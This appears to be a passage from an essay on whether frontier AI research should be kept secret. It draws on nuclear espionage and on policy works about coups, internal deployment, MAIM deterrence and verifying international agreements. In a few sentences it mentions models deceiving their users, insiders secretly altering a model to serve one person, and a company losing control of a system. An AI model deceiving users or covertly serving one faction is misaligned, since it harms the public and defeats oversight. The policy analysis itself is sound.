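The Soviet Union tested its first bomb, which closely followed the stolen design, on 29 August 1949, a little over four years after the American test. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway estimates that espionage saved the Soviet Union one or two years. On that estimate, perfect secrecy would have lengthened the American lead from about four years to five or six. Soviet scientists still had to find uranium, build reactors and produce plutonium themselves.

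Someone who steals a training method still has to train a model, much as the Soviet Union still had to build a bomb after Fuchs described one. Stolen weights are already a working model, so the nuclear comparison supports strict protection for weights better than it supports the same protection for everything researchers know.

### What secrecy could cost

Nick Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) separates openness about capabilities from openness about safety. Bostrom argues, as Aschenbrenner later did, that publishing capability research could let competitors catch up and leave the leader less time for precautions. But Bostrom thinks sharing safety techniques is probably beneficial, since everyone gains if a careless competitor adopts them.

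The same paper can contain safety findings that would help other developers and details that a company wants to keep secret. A method for detecting when a model is deceiving its users is useful to every developer, but demonstrating it convincingly may reveal how the model reasons. A company with strict secrecy rules may withhold the whole paper because checking each detail takes too long. Safety researchers inside the company may also miss the cause of a model's dangerous behaviour if they don't know how a colleague trained it.

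*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) raises a political objection to secrecy. A ruler normally needs the cooperation of soldiers, officials and engineers, who can refuse an illegal order. A small group with exclusive access to very capable AI could replace them with models built to obey. Davidson and colleagues therefore want several institutions to know what the leading models can do and how their developers use them. They still want the weights protected, because an intruder or insider could secretly alter a model to serve one person.

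Secrecy can also hide a danger from people who would otherwise act on it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) warns that a company could use its most capable systems to speed up its own research long before releasing anything comparable. Governments might learn of the resulting jump in capability only after the company had lost control of a system or gained enormous power. The incidents with OpenAI's unreleased models in July 2026 give this concern some support, because the public learned many of the details only when OpenAI chose to disclose them.

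Supporters of secrecy can reply that a government could inspect a company confidentially and learn of a danger without telling competitors. But this would concentrate knowledge in a government that might want the technology for itself. Independent researchers, a legislature or a court could check the officials only if they also had some access. Each additional group with access makes abuse harder to hide but leaks more likely.

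### Why rivals may need to see each other

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang oppose Aschenbrenner's approach for a different reason. They argue that if one country tried to build an AI that could dominate other states, those states would spy on the project and, if it came too close to succeeding, sabotage it, first with covert cyberattacks and perhaps eventually by bombing its data centres. They call this deterrent Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction.

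Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think a secret national project modelled on the Manhattan Project would invite such an attack. Data centres large enough for it would be hard to hide, and rivals who saw them but didn't know what was happening inside might assume the worst. If each side can see that the other isn't close to a decisive advantage, neither has reason to strike. They still want companies to protect weights from terrorists and other rogue actors, because the threat of retaliation is less likely to deter them.

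It is hard to know when a rival is close. A satellite can photograph a data centre and its power supply but can't show what the chips are training. If better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given result every eight months, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 35,000 in a year and 12,500 in two. Intelligence about buildings would become less informative each year, so a worried state would also want to know about training methods, which are the secrets companies most want to keep from it.

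An intelligence service could also overestimate what it sees and provoke an unnecessary attack. Nuclear powers can recognise a missile launch, but no equally clear event marks the point at which AI becomes dangerous.

A negotiated agreement could define what each side has to reveal. *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten ways to detect a violation. Some, such as inspecting data centres, require the other country's cooperation. Satellite images, whistleblowers, financial intelligence, and records of energy use and imports do not. A state that planned to cheat would keep inspectors away from its hidden sites, so the methods that don't need its permission are the most important for finding them.

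*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent layers of checking. Three rely on features built into chips or on devices attached to them, and three rely on people, through measures such as whistleblower programmes. To take an invented figure, if each layer independently had a 30 percent chance of catching a violation, the chance that at least one would catch it is 1 − 0.7⁶, or about 88 percent. Real layers could fail together, for instance if a government hid both the chips and the staff. Baker, Kulp and colleagues warn that most of the necessary technology hasn't been built or properly tested.

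Arms control offers a precedent. In the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union each agreed not to interfere with the other's "national technical means" of verification, which included spy satellites. They kept their weapon designs secret but accepted that the other side would count their launchers. An AI agreement could try to make a similar distinction by letting outsiders learn how many chips a project uses and what its models can do, but not how it trains them.

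The United States already wants this kind of view into other countries' AI. NSPM-11, a White House policy, prioritizes collecting intelligence on foreign AI that threatens American security, and the same section offers companies help against spies. Other governments presumably also want to collect intelligence on foreign AI and protect their own companies. If only one side can see the other's AI, the side that can't see has to guess, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang consider dangerous.

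Useful visibility is hardest to separate from theft when the information comes from a person. An engineer who could tell a foreign government about an illegal training run could also describe the method. Under current American law, he might face prosecution even if he thought he was preventing a war. A treaty could let him report the run to an international inspector who was forbidden to ask about the method, but both governments would have to trust that inspector more than they now trust each other.
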